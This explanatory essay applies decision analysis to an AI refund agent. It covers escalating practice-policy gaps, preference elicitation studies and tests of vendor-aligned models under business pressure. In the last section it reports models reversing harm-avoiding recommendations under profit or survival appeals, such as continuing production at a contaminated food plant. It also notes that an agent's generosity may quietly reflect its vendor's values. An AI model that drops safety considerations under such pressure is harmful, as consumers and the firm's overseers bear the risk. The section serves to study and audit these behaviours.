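The cost of asking depends on whether the agent asks about each case or about the pattern. Suppose the retailer gets 160 late returns a year and an analyst thinks there is a 70% chance that the head of operations would endorse the managers' practice. Each refund wastes £40 if she wouldn't endorse it, and each refusal leaves the retailer £60 worse off if she would have endorsed a refund. Following practice has an expected cost of £12 per return, or £1,920 a year, and following policy has an expected cost of £42 per return, or £6,720 a year. If preparing a report and getting a ruling costs £200, asking once is cheaper than following practice by the 17th return. If a gap between practice and policy comes up only twice a year, it would be better to follow the likelier answer until there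 are more cases.

This calculation assumes that the head of operations reads the report and answers correctly. She is less likely to if the agent sends 40 of them, which would also cost £8,000. The agent should therefore estimate what each gap costs and report the most expensive few first. A useful report might read:

- **Policy:** returns within 30 days.
- **Practice:** managers paid for 140 of 160 returns on days 31 to 40, at a cost of £5,600. Three years ago they paid for 30 of 150.
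- **Reason:** the courier missed the collection in 110 of the 140 cases.
- **Choices:** extend the limit to 40 days, make an exception for missed collections, or enforce the limit.

The figure from three years ago lets the head of operations see how far the practice has moved in total. The recorded reasons let her approve part of the practice and stop the rest.

If she approves it, her approval is something like what lawyers call *ratification*, in which someone with authority adopts a decision that another person made without that authority. Ratification generally requires knowledge of the relevant facts. If she learned from the report only that managers "sometimes accept late returns", her approval wouldn't cover 140 refunds. She also can't ratify a practice that the law forbids. The retailer should record who made the ruling, which cases it covers and when someone will review it, so that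 it doesn't become another habit nobody remembers choosing.

Wells Fargo's experience suggests sending the report to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the answer. If the head of operations has a refund-cost target, a copy could go to the internal auditor, who could take it to the board if nobody replied.

Until there is a ruling, the agent needs a default. For late returns, it could follow the policy in its own decisions but refer a claim to a manager when it fits the exceptions managers usually make. Customers would still benefit from the managers' judgement, and the agent wouldn't turn an unapproved habit into a rule. Where waiting for a manager could lead to someone being injured, the agent should take the safer action first and report it afterwards.

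### Asking people what results they want

A head of operations who rules on one gap at a time may contradict herself. The retailer could instead ask her what results she wants and work out the rules from her answers.

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare results for the whole system of allocating donor hearts. Earlier studies often asked people which of two patients should get an organ, which Zilberstein and colleagues argue confuses means with ends. In one comparison, the second option added 0.7 years of life per donor heart and raised one-year survival on the waiting list from 53.5% to 67.4%, but lowered the transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities from 62.6% to 57.2%. Participants could choose either option or answer "too close to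 call".

The method assumes that each person scores an option by a weighted sum of six results. Every answer rules out some possible weights, and a program chooses the next question to narrow down the rest. The same process would work at the refund desk:

1. Plan A costs £22,000 a month in refunds and loses 60 customers. Plan B costs £25,000 and loses 40. If the head of operations prefers B, she values keeping a customer at £150 or more, because B spends an extra £3,000 to keep 20.
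2. Plan C costs £30,000 and loses 30. If she prefers B to C, she values keeping a customer at £500 or less.
3. A third question with a price of £325 per customer would halve the remaining range.

Twenty-six people completed the transplant study, answering an average of 40 questions each. The weights fitted to their answers predicted 76% of their responses to ten further test questions. On average, they gave 37% of the weight to years of life gained and 28% to survival on the waiting list, but only 4% to the distance a heart travels. These averages conceal a lot of disagreement, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points for waiting-list survival.

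Zilberstein and colleagues then designed an allocation policy to maximise the average weighted score and tested it in a simulation based on records from 2019. It achieved 95% of the score that perfect foresight would have allowed, compared with 66% for the current American rules. Most of this improvement didn't depend on the survey, since a simple policy that gave each heart to the patient with the most years of life to gain scored 92%.

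The 66% also doesn't show that the American rules contradict the values of the people responsible for them. The participants came from academic communities, more than half had doctorates, and the study used the participants' weights to score the rules. The retailer would have to put its questions to people entitled to set its priorities.

It would also have to limit the number of questions. Another 22 people started the transplant survey but gave up after an average of about eight questions. The retailer could ask fewer questions by using two or three results instead of six.

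Asking for explanations may not help much either. Thirteen participants explained some of their choices in writing. Language models that read these explanations predicted at most 79% of the participants' test answers, while the weighted sum alone predicted 82%.

The answers would still be about imaginary plans, so the retailer should compare them with its log. If the head of operations values keeping a customer at £300 but managers' decisions imply £100, one of those values may have to change. That is another gap to report, and this one can be stated in pounds.

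### Limits set by the model's vendor

Even after the retailer has settled its priorities, its agent may not fully adopt them. Most firms use a language model that a vendor has already trained towards values such as honesty and avoiding harm, a process called alignment. Park tested how far such models would change their recommendations under pressure from a business.

The test used 20 dilemmas, each with one option that fitted the vendor's values and another that served a business aim. In one, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and managers can halt production or keep going and monitor the contamination. Park put each dilemma to a model 50 times in neutral terms, then 50 times under each of three pressures: duty to shareholders, a financial crisis and competition. Park counted a reversal when the model mostly chose the vendor's option in neutral terms but mostly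 chose the business option under pressure.

| Model | Dilemmas where it first favoured the vendor's option | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before alignment | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after alignment | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

The two Llama rows are the best evidence, because the models differ only in the training that followed the first stage. Park also offers a measure of how far a model has to move before it reverses. If it initially chooses the vendor's option with probability *p*, the distance to an even chance is

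½ ln(0.5 / *p*) + ½ ln(0.5 / (1 − *p*))

The distance is 0.51 when *p* is 0.9 and 1.61 when *p* is 0.99, so a recommendation that looks only slightly firmer can be much harder to shift. In the aligned Llama model, reversals became rarer as the distance grew, though the comparison covered only 19 dilemmas.

The models were small, and the pressures were brief appeals to profit or survival. A model that won't carry on producing suspect food may still follow a signed instruction to pay £20 for a third late parcel. The limits can also protect a firm from its own practice. Neither commercial model reversed in any dilemma about honesty, so an agent built on one might have refused to forge a signature at Wells Fargo. It is less clear whether the agent would have refused to recommend a needless savings account to a customer willing to open one.

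Alignment also changed whose interests the models put first. When Park asked the Llama models to rank five groups affected by a business decision, shareholders came first 69% of the time before alignment and 28% after, while customers rose from 8% to 42%. A refund agent's generosity might therefore come from its vendor, and approvals given without reading would hide this.

Further training by the firm may only partly solve this. In *Aligning AI Decision-Making with Organizational Values*, Foster and Rawski used a model's choices in invented business scenarios to estimate how much weight it gave each of four groups. It gave shareholders 34% with no guidance and 57% when told it worked for a profit-maximising firm. After training on examples in which only shareholders counted, it gave them 73% and still gave employees 27%. Foster and Rawski also point out that their method requires leaders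 to state coherent priorities in advance, which many can't do.

The retailer can run the same kind of check on its own agent. It could instruct the agent to treat long-standing customers' claims as if they were $40 smaller, give it several hundred invented claims, and fit the logit model to its decisions. If the estimated reduction is $25, the instruction has only partly worked. Park recommends repeating such tests whenever the vendor updates the language model. Where the amount matters, the retailer can have ordinary software calculate the refund and leave the language model to write the reply.
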